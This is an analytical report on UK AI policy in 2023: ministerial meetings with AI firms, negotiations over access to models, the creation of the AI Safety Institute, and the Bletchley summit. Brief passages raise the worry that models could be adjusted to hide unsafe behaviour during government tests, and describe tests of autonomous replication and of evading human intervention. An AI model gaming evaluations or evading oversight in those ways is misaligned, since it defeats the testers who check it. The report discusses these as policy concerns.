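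Some choices in this count are debatable. It leaves out five separate meetings with Google, its parent Alphabet or another of its units because Google also lobbied on online safety and competition law, but AI was often on the agenda. According to the Daily Mail's *Rishi and Google plot ways to police AI* (2023), Sunak met Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, two days after the Downing Street roundtable, and Downing Street said that they had discussed "the right regulatory guardrails". The UK Government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, July to September 2023* shows that he met Google again that summer about AI and two bills.

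However, the count leaves out independent scientists. Hinton had two meetings, if his entries for 10 May refer to the same one. On 17 October Donelan met Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. If we treat both men as safety advocates, the companies still lead by nine meetings to three, but the advocates' best access came through eminent individuals rather than organisations.

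Other civil society groups got slightly more access than the safety nonprofits. In June, Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) complained that civil society was "notably absent" from the roundtables at Downing Street and DSIT. This was a little unfair to Berry, who had held a roundtable with the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Trades Union Congress and others two weeks earlier. On 30 October he met separately with Connected by Data and the consumer group Which?, but the summit was only two days away, so neither meeting is likely to have changed much.

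### What the lists leave out

All the figures above are minimums, because the lists are incomplete even for ministers. Smith attended the Downing Street meeting, according to the joint statement, but DSIT did not include it in her entries. Another of her entries has the note "come back to for list" where the names should be. Berry's entry for a meeting about AI on 27 September has no names. In the UK Government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, October to December 2023* (2024), the only entry for Sunak on the second day of the Bletchley summit is a meeting with Elon Musk's companies, although Sunak was the host. The Cabinet Office (2024) did list a roundtable Dowden held that day with all three companies and several research organisations, including the AI Now Institute.

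A larger gap concerns special advisers, the political appointees who often work most closely with a minister. They have to declare hospitality and meetings with senior media figures, as the Cabinet Office's *special advisers transparency publications* explain, but not ordinary meetings with companies or nonprofits. The government's reason, which Spotlight on Corruption (2024) quotes, was that special advisers cannot authorise spending or use statutory powers. That is a poor reason if the aim is to find out who influenced a decision, because an adviser can persuade a minister without any legal power.

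The UK Government's *Number 10 special advisers hospitality, April to June 2023* (2023) records that Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, accepted a dinner from Faculty, a London AI company, on 23 May, the night before the meeting with the three chief executives. We know about the dinner only because Faculty paid for it, and we don't know whether they discussed the meeting. WhatsApp messages and other informal contacts mostly leave no public record. Transparency International UK (2026) noted that in December 2023 the government issued more detailed guidance on describing meetings, too late for most of this period.

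Contacts on both sides are probably missing because of these gaps. A company with a lobbying office can phone an adviser, while the advocates were more likely to deal with officials, or with Clifford and Ian Hogarth, whose meetings don't belong in a minister's list. The ratio of nine to none is good evidence that the companies had better formal access to ministers, but it is little help in judging who was supplying the government with ideas.

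The published meeting lists can be checked in Anthropic's case, because a public committee examined Sunak's earlier dealings with the company when he applied in 2025 to become a paid adviser to it. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records one roundtable, on 24 May, and no one-to-one meeting while he was Prime Minister. He might also have come across Anthropic at large events such as the Bletchley summit. The letter agrees with the published lists but isn't fully independent of them, since the committee relied on Sunak and the Cabinet Office. It also shows only part of Anthropic's access to government, because the company met Sunak only once, alongside two rivals, but met his ministers alone four times in six months.

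OpenAI had only one private meeting in nine months, fewer than DeepMind or Anthropic, and it came four months after Sunak announced the promise. The UK Government's *Rt Hon Rishi Sunak MP meetings, April to June 2024* (2024) shows that Sunak later met OpenAI alone about AI safety, on 8 April 2024. Yet OpenAI was party to the same agreement as the other two companies. It didn't need many meetings to have bargaining strength, because it had a model the government wanted to test.

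### "Early or priority access"

In his London Tech Week speech on 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced that the companies had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models, which it would use for research and safety work. He said this would help to "build better evaluations" and improve the government's understanding of "the opportunities and risks of these systems". He presented the commitment as part of a partnership between academics, "brilliant AI companies, and a government that gets it".

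The promise was for early or priority access, so a company could keep it by giving only one of the two. Early access presumably means access before the public gets the model, but priority access could mean no more than a place at the front of the queue for a model already on sale. Sunak did not say how many models the promise covered, how long before a launch testers would get them, or what a company would do if the testers found something dangerous.

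TIME reported that the chief executives had agreed in May to give access before release. If so, the companies negotiated the wording down to a weaker promise, which would be a clear example of content influence. But later events may have shaped TIME's account of the May conversation, as they seem to have shaped its account of the extinction statement. By January 2025 the Institute had tested at least three leading models before launch, so "prerelease" was by then the natural way to describe the promise.

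Journalists noticed at once that the promise was vague. Tech Monitor, in an article that the New Statesman republished, asked all three companies how the access would work. Only Anthropic replied, saying it supported Sunak's work and looked forward to collaborating. A week after the speech, TNW's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) said it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, and warned that without a legal framework the companies might influence the safety rules for their own products.

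According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant when Sunak announced it. Announcing it first helped the government, because the companies could no longer withdraw without embarrassment. But Sunak had already taken the credit, so he too needed the talks to succeed, and everything still to be settled depended on the companies' consent.

### The request for model weights

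The team's main decision was where to test the models. If the companies shared their model weights, officials could run the models on secure government computers. They could then ask about nuclear secrets or bioweapons without outsiders seeing the questions, and examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. If the companies gave access only to models on their own machines, testers could just type questions and read the answers, and the companies could in principle watch.

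The government asked for the weights. TIME says the companies considered this "a complete nonstarter". The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. If they gave the weights to one government, others would ask too, including undemocratic ones. An Anthropic spokesperson said sharing weights would have "significant security implications", according to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*. The company preferred to offer its model through an API, which lets outside computers send questions to the model without receiving the weights.

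The security argument was convenient for the companies, but it was also a good one. Anyone who steals a model's weights can use it without the developer's safeguards, and each additional place that stores the weights is another target. Someone worried about catastrophic misuse might have sided with the companies, so the refusal is not a simple case of the companies putting commercial interest ahead of safety.

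TIME gives two reasons why the government dropped its request for the model weights. It "quickly became clear" that a chat interface would be enough for the tests officials wanted to run, and they privately conceded that they should never have asked for the weights. They also believed that staying on good terms with the companies mattered far more than winning the argument, since the whole programme relied on access that the companies could withdraw.

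The first reason deserves some suspicion. It makes the retreat look like an ordinary technical correction, and people who have lost a negotiation often say that they didn't need what they asked for. The timing doesn't fit very well either. If a chat interface had obviously been enough, officials would probably have stopped asking for more access sooner. But on 29 September, more than three months after Sunak's speech, Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023) relayed a Financial Times report that they were still negotiating to examine the internal workings of the models. Neowin's *UK government wants firms to explain the inner workings of their AIs*, drawing on the same report, named model weights among the things the government wanted to inspect.

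Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that some experiments could still only take place inside the companies, and that the Institute might seek the model weights later: "We will ask again, more intensely, if we need that access in the future." In January 2025, according to TIME, the Institute still lacked the infrastructure and expertise to study weights properly, and the 2023 Taskforce had presumably been even less able to do so. The companies' refusal was probably the deciding factor, but it mattered less because the government could not yet have made full use of the weights.

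### Logs and secrets

The government did not have the models' weights, and it remained worried that companies would watch its tests. Some researchers feared that if a company saw the questions, it could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests on their servers or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models.

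They got round that restriction by testing on harmless substitutes. Irving gave the example of asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. He argued that if a model can design advanced experiments for the harmless virus, it can do the same for the dangerous one. This is a reasonable way to measure general laboratory skill, but it works less well for finding out whether a model has learned a particular secret, such as a detail of weapon design, because no harmless question has the same answer.

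The companies made a real concession on logs, giving up information about how their products were performing and a record that might have helped them detect misuse. But TIME mentions no means of checking, so the government had to trust them to keep to it. The limit on classified material was largely a consequence of the earlier refusal. No government would want to put its secrets on a private company's computers, so the most sensitive tests could not be run while the models stayed there.

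### Whose policy was it?

On the available evidence, the government took the initiative on access. Sunak asked for it, and officials then spent months asking for much more than the companies wanted to give. The companies may still have been content to give limited access, because government testers would know things about weapons that they did not, and a voluntary arrangement might make a compulsory one seem less urgent. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of who prevailed, since both sides could gain from it.

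The dispute over model weights is a better test, because the two sides clearly wanted different things and the companies won. They had veto influence, which rested on structural power.

The advocates' influence is harder to establish. They weren't at the meeting, and no published account shows one of their organisations proposing the promise or taking part in the talks over the weights. But the talks continued through the summer of 2023, when Hogarth, a signatory of the pause letter, was already chairing the 2023 Taskforce. TIME does not say who in government decided to ask for the weights. If it was Hogarth or someone he had recruited, what looks like government initiative was partly also the advocates' influence from inside government.

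## How a £100 million AI fund became a safety body

When ministers gave the Taskforce £100 million in April 2023, they mainly wanted it to get British AI into British public services. By November it had become a testing body, the AI Safety Institute, and the rest of its original job had gone back to the department. A widely read Politico article attributed Sunak's change of direction to people who fear an AI catastrophe. The dates only partly support this. Ministers turned towards safety before most of the safety researchers arrived, but the researchers then seem to have taken the change much further.

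### What ministers wanted in April

In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, published on 24 April 2023, Sunak and Donelan gave the fund's purpose as "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption" of foundation models. "Sovereign" roughly meant that Britain would control the capabilities itself. The money would go on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and the first pilots in public services would start within six months. Ministers made a mostly economic case, citing research that widespread use of these models could triple the growth rate of national productivity.

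Safety was already part of the plan. Donelan said the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the "safety and reliability" of AI systems, and that the 2023 Taskforce would prioritise this. Her reason was that it would lead the public and businesses to trust the technology enough to adopt it. The announcement did not mention catastrophe or government testing of companies' models. That summer, ministers changed what they meant by safety, from making products trustworthy to finding out whether the most advanced models were dangerous.

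| Date in 2023 | Event | Purpose of the 2023 Taskforce at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Ministers announce £100 million | British capability and wider use of "safe and reliable" models |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the three chief executives | Apparently still mainly better public services |
| 12 June | Sunak announces the promise of access to models | Research and safety |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes chair | Safety research before the summit, alongside British capability |
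| 7 September | Ministers rename it the Frontier AI Taskforce | Evaluating risks from the most advanced models |
| 2 November | It becomes the Institute | Testing, safety research and sharing information |

### The turn in May and June

The first change therefore happened in the 25 days between the Downing Street meeting and Hogarth's appointment. In a speech on 12 June, quoted by TIME, Sunak said that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". Six days later, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research as "a key focus" for the coming months. The announcement still included the aim of building British capability in foundation models, but now well down the text.

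Sunak had announced both the summit and the promise of access before Hogarth took over, so Hogarth can't have caused the first change as chair. He may have helped to cause it through an essay he published in the Financial Times in April, which opposed the race to build "God-like" AI. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) quotes his warning that this race could "usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Ministers may also have settled on safety first and then looked for someone who believed in it.

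A third possibility is that officials wanted an investor. They introduced Hogarth as an entrepreneur with "strong commercial experience" and good connections in the AI business, and did not mention his essay or his signature on the pause letter. But they may have left these out to be tactful, since the government did not support a pause.

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement fits the dates better. It came out on 30 May, early enough to influence what Sunak did with the 2023 Taskforce in June, though it carried weight partly because the heads of the three companies had signed it. DeepMind may also have influenced Sunak more directly. According to the New Statesman, Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. The magazine doesn't date the briefing, but Sunak's only recorded private meeting with DeepMind that spring was on 24 April, the day he announced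 the £100 million. If Hassabis helped to alarm Sunak, DeepMind contributed to the turn towards safety, whether or not it wanted a government testing body.

Money may have mattered too. Hogarth told TIME that companies were "spending $100 million just on a single training run", which would have used up most of his budget. He thought Britain could not compete in building frontier models but could contribute to safety research, which is "much less capital-intensive". Ministers had promised sovereign capability on £100 million, so they had a good reason to choose a cheaper goal even without pressure from campaigners. No published document shows that they reasoned this way.

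### Where the design came from

In both announcements, ministers said they had modelled the 2023 Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid pandemic. That body, led by the venture capitalist Kate Bingham, bought vaccines from competing firms before anyone knew which would work. The precedent explains why the new body, unusually, had a chair from outside government who reported directly to the Prime Minister, with "delegated authority" to make decisions quickly. But a body designed to buy things was better suited to the April plan, which mentioned procurement, than to safety testing, and the safety mission came from elsewhere.

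The April plan also resembled a proposal from the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank. In February 2023, Blair and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, had called for sovereign general-purpose AI systems to support public services. In June the think tank proposed a national laboratory, called Sentinel, to research and test safe AI, which was much more like the later AI Safety Institute. But the June report came out in the same week as Sunak's speech of 12 June, by which time he had already promised access to models for safety research. Officials may have seen a draft, but the February proposal is the more plausible influence, and it favoured the policy that ministers later dropped.

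Matt Clifford was probably the most important designer of the 2023 Taskforce. He advised Sunak and Donelan on setting it up while they looked for a chair, and a TIME profile credits him with helping to design it. He is hard to place with either the AI companies or the independent safety advocates. He spoke publicly about existential risk on 5 June, but he was also on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, and DeepMind's founders had invested in his business.

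The other person with a strong claim is Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student who became Donelan's adviser on AI. When Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, he said he had spent two years creating the Institute, the summit and a national computing resource for AI research. UKTN (2024) reported this, along with Clifford's comment that "few people deserve more credit". But Hogarth wrote in his first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), that Rajkumar had paused his PhD to join the department in April 2023, only sixteen months before he left. Ministers had first announced the Taskforce that March, so on Hogarth's dates Rajkumar arrived too late to have devised the original plan but in time to help change it. If he had been in government since 2022, he could have done both.

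The 2023 Taskforce's director, Oliver Ilott, also came from Downing Street, where he had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Before that, he had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Sunak's special advisers probably helped with the design too, but they don't have to publish their ordinary meetings, and TIME did not name the "small team inside Downing Street" that worked on access to models. According to the published evidence, the designers were political insiders and technical advisers, and none came from a safety nonprofit.

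### The board and the first researchers

The advocates are much easier to find among the people who joined later. Hogarth announced seven members of an advisory board on 7 September:

- **AI researchers:** Yoshua Bengio, and Paul Christiano, who had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, after running a safety team at OpenAI.
- **National security officials:** Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security.
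- **Others:** Clifford, as vice-chair, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.

None of them worked for any of the three companies at the time, and none came from a union or a rights group. Security officials outnumbered AI researchers, which may help explain why Hogarth told TIME that cyberattacks and biological threats would come before the longer-term dangers in his essay. When ministers renamed the Institute in February 2025, he said its focus had been on security "from the start". Fortune (2025) pointed out that it had also worked on manipulation and bias. Hogarth's remark fairly describes an important part of the Institute, but not the plan of April 2023.

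Hogarth and Rajkumar began hiring in July. Hogarth reported their progress in combined years of experience with frontier AI: 3 in June, when Rajkumar was the department's only frontier AI researcher, 50 in September and 150 at the end of October. In *AI Safety Institute* (2024), Hogarth reported 168 years in January and a team of 23 technical researchers. If both figures cover the same people, they average about seven years each, which implies a broad definition of "frontier AI", since ChatGPT was only about a year old. The number of researchers is a better measure, and it had passed 30 by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

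The first two academics Hogarth named were Yarin Gal of Oxford, as research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge, who helped to plan the research. Other early recruits had worked at Microsoft or DeepMind, or at one of three safety organisations: the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Hogarth did not say how many people came from each.

In October he added Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, and Rumman Chowdhury, a well-known specialist in the present-day harms AI causes to society. By February both Chowdhury and Krueger had left, Krueger to return to academic work and "advocacy around AI safety". Geoffrey Irving arrived from Google DeepMind as a research director, and former company staff held several of the senior jobs.

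Leung and Irving came from AI companies, but both had worked on safety there, and Irving was known for research on how people might control AI systems more capable than themselves. Their concerns were largely the same as the advocates', so their recruitment doesn't mean that the companies had taken over.

### Eleven partners, no universities

Hogarth named all eleven partner organisations on 30 October in his second progress report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023).

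| Type | Number | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 7 | ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research, RAND, Collective Intelligence Project, OpenMined |
| Companies | 4 | Trail of Bits, Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific |
| Universities | 0 | None |

The first four nonprofits in the table work mainly on severe risks from AI. RAND is a much older American research organisation with long experience of defence policy, the Collective Intelligence Project studies how the public could help to govern technology, and OpenMined builds software for sharing data and models safely. Universities supplied individual researchers, and Bristol was to host a new supercomputer, but no university or developer of frontier models was itself a partner.

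The advocates had gained a great deal in a short time. More than a third of the Taskforce's partners in 2023 were organisations with no recorded private meetings with ministers that year. In the same report, Hogarth thanked people who had been "rooting for the Taskforce behind the scenes", including some who had used up goodwill with company leaders to promote its work, which suggests that its network of supporters reached into the companies.

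The choice of partners probably influenced the tests. Hogarth's first report had noted that ARC Evals measured "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of a model to copy itself and cope with new circumstances, for OpenAI and Anthropic. The plans ministers set out for the Institute in November included tests of whether models could replicate autonomously and adapt to human attempts to intervene. An official who thought only about productivity or cyberattacks would have been unlikely to propose such tests. This is good evidence that the advocates influenced the content of policy, although officials could also have picked up the idea from OpenAI or Anthropic.

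### Politico's investigation and the replies

Laurie Clarke's Politico article, which linked Sunak's change of direction to effective altruism, appeared on 14 September, a week after Hogarth named his board.

Two days before the Bletchley summit, the journalism nonprofit The Citizens published *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) in Byline Times. The article criticised Krueger and Christiano mainly for their links to effective altruism, and Clifford and Bengio mainly for financial links between their organisations and DeepMind's founders or Google. In effect, it accused the Taskforce of being too close to both safety advocates and AI companies. Both sets of links were real, but the article did not identify a decision that any of the four had changed. It also left out the three national security officials on the board, who don't fit either charge.

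The department did not respond when The Citizens asked about Christiano's financial interests and how the conflict-of-interest rules would work in practice. Officials did answer the wider criticism that they were preoccupied with science fiction. In November, Donelan said the Institute would move the discussion away from "the speculative and philosophical". A year later, Ilott and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that "AI safety isn't sci-fi" and that the sensible response to a feared danger was to measure it. This is a reasonable defence of testing, but it doesn't address the complaint about influence, because a group can have a great deal of influence by deciding which dangers the government measures.

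Bengio, Christiano and the partner organisations had no formal role until after Sunak had turned to safety, so their presence inside the 2023 Taskforce cannot explain why he did so. It can help explain how the Taskforce's aims then changed. In June, safety research was one of several aims. By September, Hogarth was describing the whole mission as building a team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI", and neither of his 2023 progress reports mentioned the promised pilots in public services.

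### The Institute, and what the companies had asked for

The UK government completed the Taskforce's change into a safety body with *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The Institute would test advanced models, carry out safety research and share information. The department would keep the other "core parts" of the Taskforce's original mission, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability. The Institute would receive the Taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding each year until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money.

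*Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) correctly reported how ministers had divided up the work, but it already misstated the Taskforce's original purpose. It said the Taskforce was created in April 2023 to build a team that could evaluate the risks of frontier models, which was not what ministers had announced that month.

The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* contains statements welcoming the Institute from seven senior technology executives, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, but none from a safety nonprofit. The companies had good reason to be pleased. The Institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any model safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Sunak had also presented it a week earlier as an alternative to rushing into regulation.

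The three companies' approval in November does not show that they had asked for such a body in the spring. Ministers quoted none of their executives when launching the Taskforce in April 2023 or appointing Hogarth in June. In April they did quote the head of Faculty, a smaller British company that later became a partner. The April plan was in some ways better for the large companies than a safety body, because a government buying AI for public services would be a customer, but a serious attempt to build sovereign models could have created a competitor.

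However, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had called for something similar much earlier, in a 2021 paper on government monitoring of AI. He wrote it with Jess Whittlestone, who later became an advocate, and it was one of the clearest precedents for the Institute. When Amodei welcomed the Institute in November 2023, he called the government's capacity "to measure and monitor" AI models critical to managing their risks.

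## Who set the agenda and guest list of the Bletchley Park summit

The government launched the Institute at the AI Safety Summit, where ministers, company heads and researchers met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Unions and rights groups accused Sunak of letting technology companies dominate the summit. The companies may well have suggested holding it, and many of them attended. But the government chose frontier AI as the subject, which favoured the safety advocates as well as the companies.

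### Where the idea came from

A House of Lords committee was the first to propose a global AI summit. Silicon UK's *AI Needs Ethics Code, Says House Of Lords* quoted the proposal in the committee's April 2018 report, *AI in the UK*, to "convene a global summit to establish international norms". But the committee considered the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligence, so it had a different kind of summit in mind. Sunak's announcement five years later did not mention the Lords.

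Two later accounts trace the summit to the Downing Street meeting of May 2023 but differ on who raised the idea. According to a December 2024 Politico article, as relayed by Ritchie and colleagues, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. TIME reported a month later that Sunak had invited the three men to a summit he was already planning.

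Both articles appeared more than a year and a half after the meeting, and TIME's sources were anonymous. The Politico article quoted Jack Clark of Anthropic praising the Institute, so its reporter had at least one company source, though not necessarily for this story. Ritchie and colleagues work for a safety nonprofit and had no obvious reason to credit the companies, but they were only repeating what Politico had published. They also write that Sunak announced in June a summit to be held at Bletchley Park in November. He had promised only a summit in Britain "this autumn", so their version, like TIME's, reflects hindsight.

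The best contemporary source is the UK government's press release *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 June, two weeks after the meeting. It lists Sunak's recent discussions with the G7 leaders and the three chief executives, and mentions the previous week's warning from "dozens of leading experts", evidently the extinction statement. It does not state whose idea the summit was, but a government press release was unlikely to credit anyone other than the Prime Minister.

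The joint statement of 24 May did not mention a summit, but this doesn't help to choose between the accounts, because Sunak would have had good reason to keep quiet about it until he met President Biden in June. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that he sought Biden's backing during that visit to Washington, and he announced the summit on the day they met.

Both accounts may be partly true. DeepMind had met Sunak alone in April, so someone from the company could have suggested a summit then and received an invitation in May. The companies probably encouraged the idea, but there is no good evidence that Sunak would have dropped it without them. Neither account mentions a safety nonprofit. The extinction statement came out after Sunak already had a plan for the summit, so it could have helped him justify the plan but could not have inspired it.

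Companies dominated the announcement. The five outsiders it quoted were from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Palantir, Microsoft and Faculty. Hassabis looked forward to a summit of "government, industry, academia and civil society", but the announcement quoted nobody from academia or civil society. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, noted that Sunak was already facing criticism for this. It contrasted him with Biden, whose officials had also met technology executives but had quickly contacted civil society groups.

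### 120 organisations and no trade union

Matt Clifford, who led the preparations, said in early October that there would be around 100 attendees because the venue was small and he wanted a focused discussion. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that he planned to divide the places roughly between cabinet ministers, company chief executives, academics and civil society.

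The government published the guest list the day before the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) names 120 organisations, not counting the British government. It puts universities, safety nonprofits and rights groups under one heading, so the table below reclassifies them. A few of these classifications are debatable.

| Group | Organisations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and industry bodies | 39 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, techUK |
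| Safety advocates | 8 | Center for AI Safety, Future of Life Institute, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Apollo Research |
| Universities and their institutes | 17 | Oxford, Stanford, Université de Montréal |
| Other research bodies | 10 | Alan Turing Institute, Royal Society, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Other civil society groups and think tanks | 12 | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Mozilla Foundation, RAND |
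| Foreign governments | 27 | United States, China, India, Kenya |
| International organisations | 7 | United Nations, European Commission |
| Trade unions | 0 | None |

The eight advocates include Apollo Research, which the government listed under industry, and Open Philanthropy, which funds safety work. Universities may also have sent people who belong in this group, such as Yoshua Bengio, who teaches in Montréal.

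Industry outnumbered the safety advocates by almost five to one. Half of the 40 organisations on the government's industry list had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The list included Google and Google DeepMind as separate entries, as well as the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had founded that year.

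However, the list doesn't show safety advocates crowding out groups concerned with present harms. It includes eight safety advocates, and about seven of the twelve groups in the civil society row work mainly on rights, discrimination or accountability. Safety advocates still had better access to the summit than to ministers. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety both got places, although neither appears in the ministers' published meetings for April to December 2023.

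The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, Open Rights Group and Connected by Data were not on the guest list. An invitation did not guarantee much influence. Vidushi Marda, whose nonprofit REAL ML was invited, complained that most of the civil society guests were British or American. She said the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room" (Perrigo, 2023, *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*).

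The UK government said in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the summit would bring together a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area". Since the area was frontier AI, this criterion favoured the companies that built the models and the advocates who had spent years writing about them. A union with long experience of employers using software to dismiss people might not have qualified.

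The most disputed invitation was probably China's. Ritchie and colleagues describe opposition from Conservative hawks, while Sunak's team believed that an agreement without China would mean far less. China attended, as did Alibaba and Tencent. The invitation looks like a diplomatic decision, and neither the three companies nor the safety advocates appear in the published account of it.

### The open letter

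On 30 October, a day before the guest list came out, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published a letter to Sunak. Connected by Data coordinated it with the TUC and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International, the AFL-CIO (the largest American union federation) and international union confederations representing tens of millions of workers.

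They called the summit "a missed opportunity" and a "closed door event", and said it focused too much on remote dangers from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They considered other harms more urgent, such as an algorithm that dismisses a worker, a lender that profiles applicants by postcode, biometric surveillance, and discredited methods of predicting crime. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones, and wanted the affected communities to have an "equal seat at the table".

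Mozilla and the AI Now Institute signed the letter and also had places at Bletchley, so the protest didn't come only from people who had been left out. But the TUC's assistant general secretary, Kate Bell, was plainly angry that unions had been "denied proper representation".

Sunak had defended his priorities four days earlier. Computer Weekly reported that he said existential risk was not something "people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be extremely serious if it materialised. Officials could also cite the small venue and their consultations before the summit, including a LinkedIn question-and-answer session. Berry met Connected by Data on the day the letter came out.

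These were reasonable answers to the charge of ignoring people, but they did not address the complaint about power. A small venue explains why the guest list was short, but not why it included 39 industry organisations and no unions.

### The programme

The June announcement said participants would agree measures to "evaluate and monitor the most significant risks from AI". Companies and safety advocates had already written together about both evaluation and monitoring. Monitoring was the subject of Clark and Whittlestone's 2021 paper. In May 2023, Google DeepMind published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, whose authors included Whittlestone and Leung. In July, Anderljung and his co-authors defined frontier AI by its potential to pose "severe risks to public safety", for example by helping with cyberattacks or biological attacks.

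The programme was therefore close to what both groups had published, so the resemblance can't show which group influenced it. Clark also had specific ideas about what should happen next. *On the UK Summit*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews what people had wanted from the summit and the 2023 Taskforce, starting with a proposal Clark made in July.

On the first day, delegates were to join roundtables with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on making frontier AI safer, according to UKAuthority's *UK government stages AI Safety Summit*. Giving developers a prominent part made sense because they knew the models best, but it also meant they helped lead a discussion of what people should expect from them.

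The programme is more informative on subjects where the groups disagreed. The Future of Life Institute had wanted a pause in training, and protesters from the group Pause AI stood at the gates asking for one. The official measures did not include a pause. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who was then running another AI company, told journalists that he opposed a pause at that time but did not rule one out in the next five years or so. Companies also disagreed with each other about whether developers should release powerful models for anyone to use and modify. Whittlestone said the summit had not allowed enough time for much progress on that question.

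Civil society groups got some of what they wanted. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, told Perrigo that the organisers seemed to have widened the scope at a late stage to include nearer-term risks. The open letter cannot have caused this, because UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) had listed election disruption, the erosion of social trust and global inequality among the topics a week before the letter appeared. Complaints since June may have contributed, but the American government was in a much stronger position to insist. In a video published with Perrigo's article, a speaker, evidently Vice President Kamala Harris, says the United States had pressed for attention to "the full spectrum of risk".

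### What the Bletchley Declaration settled

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They acknowledged short-term and longer-term risks from AI, said the creators of powerful systems were responsible for making them safe, and promised to work together to identify and reduce the risks. They singled out frontier AI, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Ilott and Leung later quoted the declaration's warning that powerful AI had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

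Perrigo, reporting from Bletchley that week, wrote that the government announced the declaration at the start of the first day. Because he wrote at the time, his account is more reliable than a TIME profile of Clifford, which describes agreement coming after "an intense two days of deliberations". Officials must therefore have settled the text beforehand, and the guests could have influenced it only through earlier contacts. This makes the guest list weaker evidence of who shaped the declaration than critics assumed.

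Safety advocates could be pleased with the warnings in the Bletchley Declaration. A year earlier, few of them could have expected the US and China to endorse a statement about catastrophic harm from AI. They also gained an ally in an important position when Sunak announced that Bengio would chair an international scientific report on the risks. The declaration held companies responsible for safety without penalizing them for failing to ensure it. That suited the companies, but it also suited the governments, which had not tried to agree on enforceable rules.

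The Carnegie Endowment (2023), which was on the guest list, wrote that the summit "beat the odds on several fronts". The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* said the results were near the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier, but warned that British influence might already have peaked.

Safety did not stay at the top of the summit series' agenda for long. In Paris in early 2025, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the American vice president, JD Vance, said, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". Britain and the United States both refused to sign the final statement. Britain complained, among other things, that the statement did not deal adequately with national security, so the British government was still defending part of the Bletchley agenda after its most powerful partner had lost interest.

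### Does talk of extreme risk help the companies?

Kak made the familiar charge that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. She also saw "complete industry capture of this conversation" and expected it to produce "regulation that further entrenches industry interests", presumably because the largest companies can best afford to comply.

The prediction about regulation fits Britain badly, since Sunak's government passed no regulation for frontier AI. The rules that Anderljung and others proposed also covered only the most capable models, so the leading developers would have borne much of the cost. Those developers might still have gained if the rules had made it harder for competitors to release models openly, which is one reason the dispute over open models mattered.

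The argument about distraction is more plausible, but ministers had chosen light-touch regulation before Sunak talked publicly about existential threats. His talk may still have made that choice easier to defend. A minister facing questions about discrimination or surveillance could point to the first summit of its kind as proof that the government took AI seriously.

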